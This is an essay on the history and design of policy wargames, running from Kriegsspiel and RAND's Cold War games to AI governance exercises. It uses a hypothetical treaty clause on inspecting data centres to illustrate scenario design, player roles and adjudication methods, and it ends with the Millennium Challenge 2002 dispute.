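# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises in AI Governance and Treaty Design

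## What policy games are and how governments came to use them

A policy game is an exercise in which people take roles, make decisions and face the consequences in a scenario about a policy problem. The roles are usually governments, ministries, companies or international bodies, and the players are officials, officers, academics or students. A wargame is a policy game about conflict. Armies have run wargames for two centuries, and governments have played out diplomatic crises in a similar way since at least the 1930s. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance now use the method to simulate emergencies and races between companies, and to test treaties that no state has signed.

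Practitioners still argue about what counts as a wargame. Bae (2022), in *Forging Wargamers*, a collection on how to train wargamers, reports heated debate and draws on the definition by Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* is a standard text. Perla's definition has four parts: an artificial setting, a simplified conflict inside it, human decisions, and consequences that follow from those decisions. The last two matter most here because they distinguish a wargame from a story or computer model, which lacks human decisions, and from a meeting, where no consequences follow. Wargamers disparagingly call such a meeting a BOPSAT, short for "bunch of people sitting around talking".

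### From free talk to fixed rules

The formats differ mainly in how much the rules determine. *Expanding the Wargaming Toolbox* (Reinhardt, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a scale that starts with seminar formats, which have hardly any adjudication (the process that turns players' moves into outcomes), and runs through matrix games to free and then rigid Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame. To illustrate these steps, suppose several states have drafted a treaty that lets inspectors into a suspected data centre, a building full of the computers that train AI systems, at 48 hours' notice, and someone wants to know what a host government would do when the inspectors arrive.

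In a seminar discussion, participants read a scenario and talk it through, with no rules for determining what each choice would cause. If one participant thinks the host would stall and another thinks it would comply, a note-taker records both opinions and the conversation moves on.

In a matrix game, the player for the host government has to act. The player might announce that guards will hold the inspectors at the gate for a day on the pretext of a fire-safety check, and argue that this will work. The other players argue that it won't. An umpire then rules on the arguments, or converts them into odds and rolls dice, and everyone has to continue from the result.

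Further along the scale, players give their moves to a control team, which runs the game, plays the missing actors and usually adjudicates. The team uses its own knowledge to decide what happens next. At the far end, a rulebook determines the outcome. For example, a table might state that each day of delay lets the host hide a fixed share of the evidence, and that figure applies even if people in the room disagree with it. Everything on the scale except the seminar discussion is a structured game, meaning that it has separate roles, defined moves and a stated method for deciding outcomes. Reinhardt and colleagues' scale puts long-term strategy and ill-defined problems towards the free end, and tactics and bounded problems towards the rigid end. That seems right, because much of what a rulebook needs can be measured, such as how fast a column marches.

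Two common terms do not fit on the scale. A tabletop exercise is any scenario that people work through in a room, without moving real equipment or staff. It may be a structured game or a guided discussion, so a report that a ministry "held a tabletop" does not show whether the participants had to make any decisions. A field exercise is a rehearsal at a real or mock site with real equipment, such as a trial inspection. It can reveal practical problems that people in a conference room would not discover, such as a measuring instrument that doesn't fit through the door.

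Policy games can also be confused with game theory, scenario writing and red teaming, which have similar names or purposes. Game theory is a branch of mathematics in which an analyst lists each party's options and how much each party values every possible result, then works out what rational parties would choose. It needs no players, so nobody can surprise the analyst by wanting something unexpected. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, thought such models were of limited use for real political negotiations. The title refers to the difficulty that negotiators spend much of their time trying to change "utilities", the values that parties put on outcomes. Scenario writing produces an account of how events might unfold, but one author decides what every party does. Most policy games start with a written scenario, and the players' decisions then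 determine what happens next. In red teaming, one group attacks a plan (or, in the AI industry, a model) to find its weak points. The attackers make the important moves, whereas in a game the defenders also get a turn and the attackers have to deal with their response.

### Kriegsspiel

In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian army needed a way to practise command in peacetime. Chess bore little resemblance to a campaign. The von Reisswitzes, a Prussian father and son, built a game that came closer. According to an exhibit by the American Public University System, they moved the game from the chessboard to a sandbox with lifelike terrain, and later to topographical maps, so that officers could play out battles on any ground for which they had a map. The army adopted the game in 1824.

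A player wrote orders, as a commander would. An impartial umpire calculated how far the troops could march in the time available and moved the blocks that represented them. When two forces met, the umpire rolled dice and read the losses from a table. Reddie, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, notes that the designers used data from the Napoleonic Wars to set how effective each type of unit was. The dice mattered as much as the tables, because an officer could lose a good position to bad luck and have to decide what to do next, which is a large part of a commander's job.

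The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* describes how Kriegsspiel grew more competitive and its procedures more minute, until many officers were using the rulebook to win when they were supposed to be studying war. In the 1870s, including in a text of 1876, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed to fix this by dropping most of the tables and letting an experienced umpire decide what would happen. This version, called free Kriegsspiel, was faster and stopped players from winning on technicalities, but its results were only as good as the umpire. Designers still dispute that trade-off.

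Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian and then German General Staff from 1857 to 1888, made wargames a regular part of officers' education. After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, many observers gave the games some of the credit. The inference was weak, since Prussia also had better artillery and moved its troops faster by rail, but it led people in other countries to take up the method. Oxford had a Kriegsspiel club by 1873, and German officers taught wargaming to their Japanese counterparts later in the century.

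In the United States, the method lasted longest at the Naval War College in Rhode Island. Reddie dates its arrival there to 1886 and credits a lieutenant, William McCarty Little; slides from the British wargaming conference Connections UK give 1887. The college divided its games into "board maneuvers" for tactics and "chart maneuvers" for strategy, and played them for decades, often against "Orange", which stood for Japan. One tactical game in 1923 showed how much depended on finding the enemy's ships first. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that the games had anticipated every Japanese tactic in the Pacific war except the kamikaze pilots. The college played against Japan for so long that its games also included many events that never happened, so his remark is weak evidence of foresight, though it is usually quoted as proof of it. A more modest lesson is that Prussia and the Naval War College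 benefited from wargames because future commanders played them repeatedly.

### RAND takes out the numbers

Military wargames were of little use to foreign ministers, and some governments had tried to fill this gap before 1945. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) recounts that the German armed forces began holding large political and military games in the early 1930s, with politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry taking part. One was about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941, a Japanese institute for the study of total war gamed the coming attack on the United States. Both cases suggest that playing through a crisis does not necessarily make governments peaceable.

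American researchers took up political gaming in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation funded by the US Air Force. Nuclear weapons had created a problem that nobody had experience with. RAND's staff responded with two rival games, both called "Cold War Game", which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs from the archives.

RAND's mathematicians built their game first, and it was close to the rigid end of the scale. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another, stir up strikes and go to war, and the rules gave each action a numerical effect. A country hit by a hydrogen bomb, for example, lost half its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military strength, and had a quarter of its effective population tied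 up in emergency work the next year. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to be used in building the model but not in playing the game. A player was to work "something like an analogue computer", taking in a situation and giving out a decision. If the game worked as intended, RAND could use it to find out the consequences of a strategy.

In one early session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who played an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of simulated time and ended in atomic war.

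RAND's social scientists thought the political model absurd. The one political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action. Helmer reasonably replied that players had bribed, threatened, intrigued against and subverted one another throughout, which surely counted as politics, and that nobody had aimed at realistic detail. But the critics had identified a deeper problem. The speed at which troops march can be measured, but nobody has a comparable figure for what happens to an alliance when one member refuses to pay for new weapons. Any number in the rulebook would therefore be the designer's guess, and that guess would look like a result when it reappeared in the game's outcome.

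So the social scientists designed a game with no such numbers. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) gave outsiders the first published description of it. A team wrote down a move, dated it and handed it to the referees, sometimes with its reasons and the effect it expected. The referees considered whether the government's laws and means would allow the move, and argued the point with the team if necessary. They also controlled who heard about the move, and could leak part of it or pass on a false version. The other teams then responded. A separate group, the Committee on Nature, supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Most teams had to do what they believed their governments would do, but the American team could follow any strategy it thought best, because the designers wanted to try out American options.

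RAND played this game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took a few days each and served mainly to work out the procedure. The third lasted four weeks, with a dozen staff working on it half-time. For the fourth, three senior State Department diplomats joined specialists from RAND, and the players did almost nothing else for a month. By then RAND had learned to set the game slightly in the future, because real news kept interfering with the invented events. In the fourth round, the Soviet team pursued a peaceful foreign policy while modernising its forces, which divided the Western allies more than threats might have done. Their quarrels led to an analysis of the conditions on which the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, which the organisers considered one of the most useful results of the project.

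Nobody in the social scientists' game used a nuclear weapon. Emery treats this as the central contrast with the mathematicians' game. On his account, realism made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions, while the mathematicians' percentages let people bomb without qualms. Players' recollections support him. One RAND participant, W. P. Davison, wrote of "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that colleagues who called for bold policies in print turned cautious once they had to act. Still, the two games had different players and different rules, and the rules alone could explain much of the contrast. Players who must do what a real government would probably do, under referees who can strike out an implausible move, are unlikely to open with hydrogen bombs. Emery concedes that the archive does not show why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use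 them.

In Bloomfield's simpler account, RAND's experimenters stopped assigning numerical values to political factors because a formal scheme would oversimplify the world and muddle the assessment of strategies. The social scientists stayed on the fringes at RAND, where mathematical models of deterrence prevailed, but their non-numerical game was much more successful elsewhere.

### MIT and the Pentagon

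Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), learned about the RAND game when Davison came to MIT as a visiting professor. Few senior officials could spare a month to play, so Bloomfield set out to shorten it. In his first attempt, in 1958, ten teams spent three days in a country house outside Boston responding to a fictional coup in Poland. Players acting as foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's rooms and conducted several negotiations at once, faster than any real diplomat could.

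The second game, in September 1960, was more tightly structured. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes an American and a Soviet team of seven people each, and a control group of two umpires and five consultants. The problem was a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. Each team studied the situation, wrote down its aims and the contingencies it foresaw, chose its moves and passed them to the umpires, who worked out the new situation and sent it back. The teams completed four of these cycles in three and a half days and never met. Each team and the control group had a military adviser. If fighting broke out, the three advisers could meet and estimate the military situation after one or three days, so that the political game could continue. Earlier designers had struggled with this because a war tended to end a political game immediately.

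Bloomfield is candid about how much the umpires steered the game. The organisers wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one, so the umpires sped up time overnight and presented each side with losses it could hardly accept without considering force. This matters when interpreting the claim that American and Soviet players "moved towards war" in the game.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize for game theory, worked with Bloomfield on these games. He liked to point out that even rigorous mathematics can't help people list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a game can think of some of those things. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Wargaming Lab*, the Pentagon adopted the Bloomfield–Schelling approach and used it to inform policy during several Cold War crises. A series of games in 1964 played through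 a projected American bombing of North Vietnam, and historians still disagree about how much the players foresaw.

By late 1964 MIT had run nine political-military games with 148 senior participants. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) asked all of them what they thought they had gained. The 82 who replied rated games most useful for teaching and training, then for policy planning, and least useful for research. But State Department respondents put policy planning first, and the group from the arms control, intelligence and information agencies put research first. Nearly every profession found games most useful for its own line of work. Barringer and Whaley concluded that players mostly came away with a sharper sense of things they already knew. That modest conclusion is easier to believe because any bias in the survey would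 probably have favored the games, since MIT was surveying its own product and those who replied may have been the ones who had enjoyed playing.

### Arms control, epidemics, cyber security and AI

Policy games also extended from crisis diplomacy to the related field of arms control. *Arms Control and Local Conflict* (Bloomfield and Leiss, 1970) summarises four games about local wars that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sponsored at MIT in 1968 and 1969. One dealt with the supply of weapons to rivals in an imaginary North African conflict. In each of the other three, the organisers gave the same crisis to two American teams, matched as closely as possible, so that they could compare the teams' decisions. All seven American teams in the series were reluctant to send troops. Bloomfield interpreted this as the influence of the Vietnam War on the players, and he warned that the games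 were not evidence of what any government was actually doing.

The paired teams were a response to a persistent complaint, which Shubik and Brewer (1971) describe in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*. Critics called free games unscientific because nobody could repeat them, while rigid games usually kept players from exploring branches the designer had not thought of. The same worry later led to the experimental wargame, which organisers repeat many times while varying one condition.

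Public health and computer security took up the method for largely non-military reasons. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) borrows a list of conditions that make a problem suitable for role-play: the outcome depends on how several actors respond to one another's decisions, nobody has a clear list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. An epidemic meets all three conditions. In June 2001, former American officials played the National Security Council in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack in which vaccine stocks ran low while cooperation between the states weakened. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security began its Cyber Storm exercises, in which agencies and companies respond to a simulated attack on computer networks that neither group could handle alone.

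Avin and colleagues were among the first to apply the method to AI, in more than thirty sessions with between three and seventy players. The early games were largely free-form. Players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided the consequences. The players enjoyed it, but the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of where AI was going, and the sessions varied so much that it was hard to find patterns across them. So the designers added structure. In the later version, eight players took fixed roles in the American and Chinese governments and in two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation divided a limited stock of research talent among projects on a chart of technologies and rolled one die for each unit of talent. Verdy du Vernois had dropped the tables because players were exploiting them, but the AI designers brought some back to rely less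 on one person's judgement. Designers of the many AI games since then have also had to decide how much to leave to the facilitator and how much to set by rules.

Games about treaties usually focus on a single clause, a provision that says who must do what, when, and with what exceptions. A clause is legally sound if it is clearly worded, fits with the rest of the treaty, and has the parties' proper consent. It can still fail in practice because it depends on people's decisions. An official must accuse another state in public, a site manager must open a door, or a minister must choose between a deadline and a trade secret. Lawyers can check the wording of the invented 48-hour rule for data centres without learning how people at the site would respond to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a real clause that depends on such decisions. It lets any party demand a challenge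 inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state. In the convention's first twenty-five years, governments accused one another of violations many times, but none requested a challenge inspection.

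## Setting the question, the scenario and the roles

A challenge inspection is a drastic step, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a milder one. A government that has doubts about another can ask it for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days. Suppose the drafters of the imagined treaty on data centres borrow this rule and want to test it in a game. Before play begins, the designer has to make several decisions, each of which can change the result: the game's purpose, the question it should answer, the events of the scenario, the roles, what each player wants and knows, and how long play will last.

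### What the game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the RAND Corporation's Center for Gaming, divides research games into four types, according to whether a game is about a problem or possible solutions, and whether its evidence has to convince only the people involved or also outsiders who never saw it played. The scheme comes from her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, and she explained it in a podcast from UC Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab.

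When people don't yet understand the problem, they need what Bartels calls system exploration, a game for finding the parts of the problem and learning how they affect one another. The rules stay loose, because a designer who could write exact rules would already understand the system. The game is much like a seminar discussion, except that each player acts for one party and has to respond to the others. If the drafters explored the clarification rule this way, they might discover that the host government can't answer without help from a company they had forgotten.

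A game about alternative conditions compares the decisions players make in two settings. For example, one group might have ten days to answer and another thirty. The designer has to keep everything else the same, including the wording of the briefs, or nobody will know what caused any difference in their decisions.

In an innovation game, players invent options, such as a way to answer the request without exposing trade secrets, so the design has to leave room for moves that nobody planned. An evaluation game tests a finished plan. It needs tighter rules, because the consequences of each move have to match what other analysis would predict. Bartels might base those consequences on technical data or past operations. She doesn't think an evaluation can prove that a plan will work, but it can expose bad side effects that the planners didn't foresee.

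Problems arise when a game's design doesn't suit its question. A loose discussion can't test whether players would meet a ten-day limit, because nothing in it delays them. A rulebook that lists five possible answers to the request will keep players from inventing a sixth. Bartels often encounters this mismatch, because people tend to expect every game to look like the one they have already seen. She also separates research games from teaching games, in which the designer already has a view of the problem and wants to pass it on. A teaching game's outcome is therefore poor evidence for that view.

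### A question that a game can answer

Some questions don't need a game. Engineers can find out whether a power meter can distinguish an AI training run from ordinary computing, and Bartels advises researchers to use good real-world observations when they have them. *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces* (Frank and Bartels, 2022) reproduces a scale by the wargamer John Hanley that helps match other questions to methods. Statistics are enough when researchers know what to measure and have plenty of data. Game theory suits problems whose parties, options and aims are all known. Games are most useful when even the list of parties and options is uncertain.

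*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional wargames fail, calls an objective "gameable" if a game can realistically meet it. It repeats a warning from Perla's earlier book that sponsors often begin with unclear goals, so the designer has to help them work out what a game can contribute.

"Does the clarification rule work?" is still too vague. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones produce specific hypotheses. Bartels narrows a question by asking what information the game should generate. Since games are about human decisions, that information is nearly always a decision, how people reached it, or how they reacted to what followed. In *Experiences with SIGNAL*, an account of an online game about nuclear escalation, Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju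 (2021) are stricter. They start from a hypothesis the data could disprove, and state what they will vary and what they will measure.

For the clarification rule, the question might be whether the host government will answer within ten days, and whether its answer will settle the matter, if the answer depends on records that a company wants to keep secret. The designer could vary whether the site actually breaks the treaty. The designer would record the day the answer arrives, whether it contains the figures the other government asked for, and what that government does next.

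The designer must also write down in advance what would count as failure, because almost any ending can look like a success to someone who likes the rule. If the site is innocent, the rule fails when the answer comes after day ten, or when it gives so little detail that the requesting government demands an inspection anyway. If the site is breaking the treaty, the rule fails when a false answer persuades the requesting government to drop the matter. An angry company or a rude exchange of letters counts as neither success nor failure.

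### The scenario and the cast

The scenario puts the players in a situation where the rule matters. Here, the requesting government has noticed that a data centre abroad uses twice as much electricity as its owner declared. In the innocent version, the host's security ministry has installed classified computers there for a purpose the treaty allows. In the guilty version, the company is also training a larger AI system than the treaty permits, and the ministry knows. The two versions look the same from outside. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a scenario should give players enough information to feel engaged without overwhelming them. For this scenario, that probably means two pages rather than twenty.

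Each player then gets a private brief, a short text that nobody on the other side reads, with what the role knows and wants. The aim fits in a sentence:

| Role | Private aim |
|---|---|
| Requesting government | Find out whether the site breaks the treaty without revealing how your intelligence service noticed it. |
| Host's foreign ministry | Send an answer that other governments will believe, because you may soon need to make a request yourself. |
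| Host's security ministry | Keep foreigners from learning what your ministry runs at the site. |
| Company that owns the site | Protect your customers' names and your technical secrets without losing your operating licence. |
| Treaty secretariat | Keep both governments in the treaty and avoid having to judge the answer yourself. |

The host government has two roles here because, if one player spoke for all of it, nobody would have to persuade the security ministry, and the game would lose a likely cause of delay. Weuve and colleagues call such groupings within a side "cells". Whether a cell holds one person or several also matters, because in games about escalation Bartels has repeatedly seen groups reach a decision that differs from the average of what their members would have chosen alone.

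Leaving a party out can make a rule look better than it is. If the company were left out, for example, the foreign ministry would already have all the records and could answer on the second day. A traditional wargame can work with just two opposing militaries, but Frank and Bartels point out that problems beyond the battlefield also involve politicians, rival agencies, other countries and private organisations. A designer with room for only five roles can let the control team play the rest, but the newspapers and allies will then act only as the control team expects them to.

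The briefs also determine whether anyone has a motive to break the rules. If every player wants to comply, the game can test only whether they are competent. If a brief orders the host to lie, nobody learns anything from the lie, because the designer chose it. A better brief for the guilty version would tell the company that it will give up a year's lead over its rivals if it stops the training run, and that it will lose its licence if inspectors discover that it has continued. The player then has to decide whether to cheat. Even so, some people won't cheat in front of colleagues. NATO Allied Command Transformation has found that some players refuse to make any decision for fear of making the wrong one, so organisers may have to promise not to report who did what.

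### What the players know, and when

The requesting government must not know which version it is playing. In SIGNAL, which Whetzel and colleagues built, three players each led a country and could write to everyone or privately to one other player, which made secret deals and deception possible. The clarification game also needs private channels, so that the host's ministries and the company can try to agree on a story without the requesting government overhearing.

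Deciding whether to tell the players that the game is about compliance is harder. Players who know will watch the deadline closely and may do what they think the organisers hope to see. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this behaviour "demand characteristics". In a real ministry, the request would arrive on a busy morning along with a trade dispute and preparations for a state visit. The designer can imitate this by announcing a game about relations between the two countries and including the request as one paper among several. However, some sessions will then be mostly about trade, and players may feel tricked unless the organisers explain themselves afterwards.

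Injects are new information or events that the control team introduces during play. For example, the team might introduce a newspaper report on day six that the army is using the data centre, which would push the host to say something in public. To compare sessions, the organisers have to introduce the report on day six in all of them. A control team that can improvise may steer the players towards the crisis it wants to study, as Bloomfield's umpires did at MIT in 1960.

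The number of turns limits which consequences players see. If play stops when the host answers, nobody finds out whether the answer was good enough. The clarification game needs at least four turns: the request, consultations, the answer and the requesting government's response. It helps not to announce which turn is last, because players who know they won't face the consequences can take risks that a government would avoid. Some games, such as RAND's Day After exercises, send players into a future crisis and then back to the present.

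Even with four turns, the game has to fit ten days into an afternoon. Whetzel and colleagues put time limits on some actions because suspense and pressure kept players focused. But compressing time is a serious problem when the game is testing a deadline. At twenty minutes a day, the host has a little over three hours to agree on a text, and the game leaves out ordinary delays, such as a lawyer waiting for a colleague to return from holiday. The game can show whether the ministries are willing to agree, but not whether their offices can work fast enough to meet the deadline.

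One remedy is to make each step take a set amount of game time. The designer might rule that the company needs four days to collect its records, the security ministry three to check them, the lawyers two and the minister two. If the steps must happen in sequence, they take eleven days, and the host will miss the deadline whatever the players do.

### Whether the scenario already contains the conclusion

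Those eleven days illustrate a common objection to policy games, that the players merely rediscover a conclusion the designer wrote into the scenario. RAND's social scientists made much the same complaint about the numbers in the mathematicians' game. Frank and Bartels raise it about rules based on theory or official doctrine, which they think may be fine for teaching but risk "baking in behavioral assumptions" in research. The risk is greater when the sponsor already favours an answer.

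The objection is right about whatever the designer has fixed. A game that opens with a request for clarification can't show how often governments would make such requests, and a game with an eleven-day procedure can't show that ten days are too few. The objection is much weaker against the players' own choices, because nothing in the scenario forces the security ministry to block the answer or the requesting government to believe it.

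Designers can also run several scenarios. *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2022) introduces "multiscenario analysis", in which analysts vary their assumptions about how the opponent thinks. Here, the designer could play both the eleven-day procedure and a seven-day one to see which results stay the same. Better still, someone could ask ministries how long they take to clear such a letter. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Bartels advises designers and sponsors to plan before the game how it will connect with other research. But running several scenarios helps only with assumptions the designer has noticed. If nobody thought that the company might refuse to hand over its records, every version will leave out that possibility.

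An outside reviewer may spot that gap, as long as the review happens while the scenario can still change. The most useful reviewer is probably someone who expects the opposite result. Another check that takes little effort is to have one group of testers play the scenario trying to make the rule succeed, and another play it trying to make the rule fail. If either group finds its task impossible, the answer was built into the scenario. Whetzel and colleagues already include a trial stage in their method. They test a prototype, often as a board game, and sometimes have to rethink the scope of the whole study.

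The remaining reply is to publish the materials. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and context behind a RAND game about nuclear war, partly to help other designers. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University is building an open archive of wargames and their data. A critic who had the briefs and rules of the clarification game could find the eleven-day figure, change it and play the game again. Governments will seldom allow materials to be published when they contain real negotiating positions, so games that use invented countries are the easiest to check.

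## How moves are made and outcomes decided

When players give orders, somebody has to decide what the orders achieve. Suppose the game about the clarification rule has reached its second turn. The requesting government is still waiting for an answer about the data centre's electricity, and its player doesn't want to rely on that answer alone, so the player orders infrared satellite pictures of the site's cooling plant every night for a week. The player expects an AI training run to keep the machines equally hot day and night, whereas ordinary customers' work would slacken after midnight. In this version of the game the company is guilty, and it has secretly told the control team that its engineers will slow the machines whenever a satellite passes over.

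The game needs adjudication to determine whether the pictures give the company away, because no player can settle that by choosing. If the requesting government had instead tried to talk the host's foreign ministry into an early answer, the person playing the ministry could have said yes or no.

### Rulebooks and umpires

Under fixed rules, the designer sets the odds before play begins. For example, a week of pictures might expose a training run on a roll of 4 or less on a six-sided die, but only on 2 or less if the company slows its machines. The control team looks up the order, applies any adjustment and rolls. If the company has slowed its machines, the chance of exposure is one in three, and anyone with the rulebook can check it.

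Such numbers are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat (2025) gives the example of a marksman who hits 80 percent of targets, which in a game becomes a roll of 8 or less on a ten-sided die. Short range adds one to that figure, while cover, a moving target or a tired shooter each subtract one, so a shot at a moving target in cover needs 6 or less. Shooting records can justify the 8, but nobody keeps comparable records on satellites and data centres. Fixed rules also fail when a player does something the designer didn't list, such as bribing a cleaner to count the machines in a data centre.

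An umpire who is free to decide outcomes can handle the case of the cleaner. The umpire receives the order, the reasoning behind it and the company's secret instruction, may consult a satellite analyst, and then decides. The ruling can be more detailed than success or failure. For example, the umpire might rule that the pictures show steady heat on four nights out of seven, which is suspicious but proves nothing. The weakness is that another umpire might have ruled differently. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) adds that umpired games can feel scripted, and that players who attribute the outcome to the umpire lose much of the value of playing.

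Many games combine the two methods. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead umpire may change or overrule. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) offers some evidence that giving umpires a starting figure makes their rulings more consistent. When AI umpires ruled again on 378 logged moves, with the same dice rolls, they changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes if they started from a rulebook figure and 14 to 16 percent if they set the odds themselves. Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and human umpires may behave differently.

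### Argument and two dice

Mouat, a British army major, has run matrix games since 1988. In his version, a player states an action, its measurable result and the reasons it should work. The other players then give reasons against it. If nobody has a good objection, the action succeeds. Otherwise the facilitator, who acts as umpire, rolls two six-sided dice, adding one for each strong reason in favour and subtracting one for each strong reason against. The action succeeds if the total is 7 or more.

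When the reasons for and against an action are evenly balanced, it succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, which happens in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, or 58 percent of the time. With one more reason for than against, a total of 6 is enough, and the chance rises to 26 in 36, or 72 percent.

| Balance of reasons | Roll needed | Ways out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more against | 9 | 10 | 28% |
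| One more against | 8 | 15 | 42% |
| Even | 7 | 21 | 58% |
| One more for | 6 | 26 | 72% |
| Two more for | 5 | 30 | 83% |

The starting chance of success is above one half because Mouat wants the story to move forward. A designer who prefers an even chance can use dice of two colours and count only half of the sevens as successes.

Suppose the requesting government's player can choose between two plans. One is to ask a newspaper to investigate, which has one reason for it and one against, giving it a 58 percent chance of success. The other is to use the satellite pictures. The player offers two reasons why this would work: training heat is steady, and the satellite company has photographed cooling plants before. An opponent objects that other kinds of computing also run all night. That leaves one net reason in favour, giving the plan a 72 percent chance. Choosing the satellite plan therefore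 improves the player's chance of success by 14 percentage points.

But the facilitator decides how much each reason weighs. Mouat suggests counting a compelling reason as two, and two or three weak ones as one. If the facilitator finds the objection compelling, the balance is even and the chance of success drops to 58 percent, the same as for the newspaper. If the facilitator also counts the two supporting reasons as one weak reason, the chance is 42 percent. The same order, defended in the same words, can therefore have a 72 or a 42 percent chance. That gap is about twice what the player gained by choosing well, and the other participants won't notice it if the facilitator announces only the final number.

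Matrix games have other weaknesses. Mouat warns of players who recite lists of trivial reasons, or repeat an accepted reason in new words to score another point. Players also have trouble using arguments that depend on secrets. The best objection to the satellite plan is that the company slows its machines, but the company's player can't say so without confessing. Mouat lets players give the facilitator a secret argument in writing. This protects the secret, but the other players can't answer the argument until it is revealed.

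### Agreement among the players

The players can also decide the outcome together by each saying what they think the pictures would show and talking until they agree. All of them then accept the result, which is valuable if the same people later have to act on the game's findings. Mouat calls this a nice idea, but he has found that it can take a long time even among professionals, and sometimes they never agree. Agreeing on the odds and then rolling is often faster. The players also have interests to protect. The company's player wants the pictures to fail, and a junior official may not want to contradict an ambassador, so Mouat has the most senior people vote last in a show of hands.

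For policy games, Mouat now prefers a method between argument and consensus. After the arguments, everyone present, including people without a role, picks a card with a probability from 10 to 90 percent, without discussion. They all reveal their cards at once, and the facilitator takes the most common or the middle value and rolls percentage dice. Mouat used the plus-and-minus method for years, but came to think that it wasted the independent knowledge in the room. The cards also give the odds as a number, which helps because, as Mouat notes, English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 percent chance. If half the room picks 20 percent and the other half 80, the organisers have found a disagreement worth studying. The method fails when competitive players vote in their own favour, so a facilitator may have to stop them from voting on their own moves.

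### The umpire as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks umpires have a more basic problem than inconsistency. In *Adjudication* (2013), he argues that the common methods become unreliable when a game explores a new kind of problem with little experience or data behind it, such as a regional nuclear war. He argues that this happens because adjudicators are the dominant players but people assume they are impartial controllers, and because designers treat the players' decisions as the main product of the game.

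The two mistakes reinforce each other, because every decision after the first ruling responds to a situation that the umpire helped to create. The requesting government will probably confront the host if the umpire rules that the pictures are clear, but may let the matter drop if the umpire rules that they show nothing. If the players choose confrontation, the result recorded in the after-action report may therefore reflect the umpire's view of infrared photography more than how governments behave. As Epstein summarises it, Downes-Martin recommends analysing the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players' and treating the reasoning behind decisions as the output worth keeping.

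This seems right for the games he has in mind, though the players' contribution still has value. They make their opening moves before any ruling, and their reasons can hold whatever the umpire decides. For example, the requesting government's player might explain that the government would keep even perfect pictures secret, because publishing them would show other countries what its satellites can see. The organisers would then have learned something about the clarification rule that did not come from the umpire.

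### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous quarrel about adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August that year. It cost $250 million and combined 13,500 troops, some of them in live manoeuvres, with 42 linked computer models. The command wanted to test new ideas for winning wars quickly through better information. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side (Blue) faced a rogue commander in a Middle Eastern country (Red), played by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general.

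Red struck first and, according to the National Security Archive (2024), defeated the simulated naval battle group in ten minutes. Van Riper (2002) describes what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report that the Pentagon took eleven years to release, and then only in part. He writes that a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience assessed the missile hits and found heavy losses. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on.

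Control then restricted Red further. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's forces, bypassing Van Riper. New rules allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight at night. The director also forbade Red to use chemical weapons. When Blue concluded that it was too weak to take four defended islands, control had the Red troops on two of them surrender. Blue couldn't find the Red commander either, so control scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. The models also let Blue fire 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have had even if the first fifty had arrived a year early. Nextgov (2002) reported that Van Riper quit midway through and called the exercise rigged.

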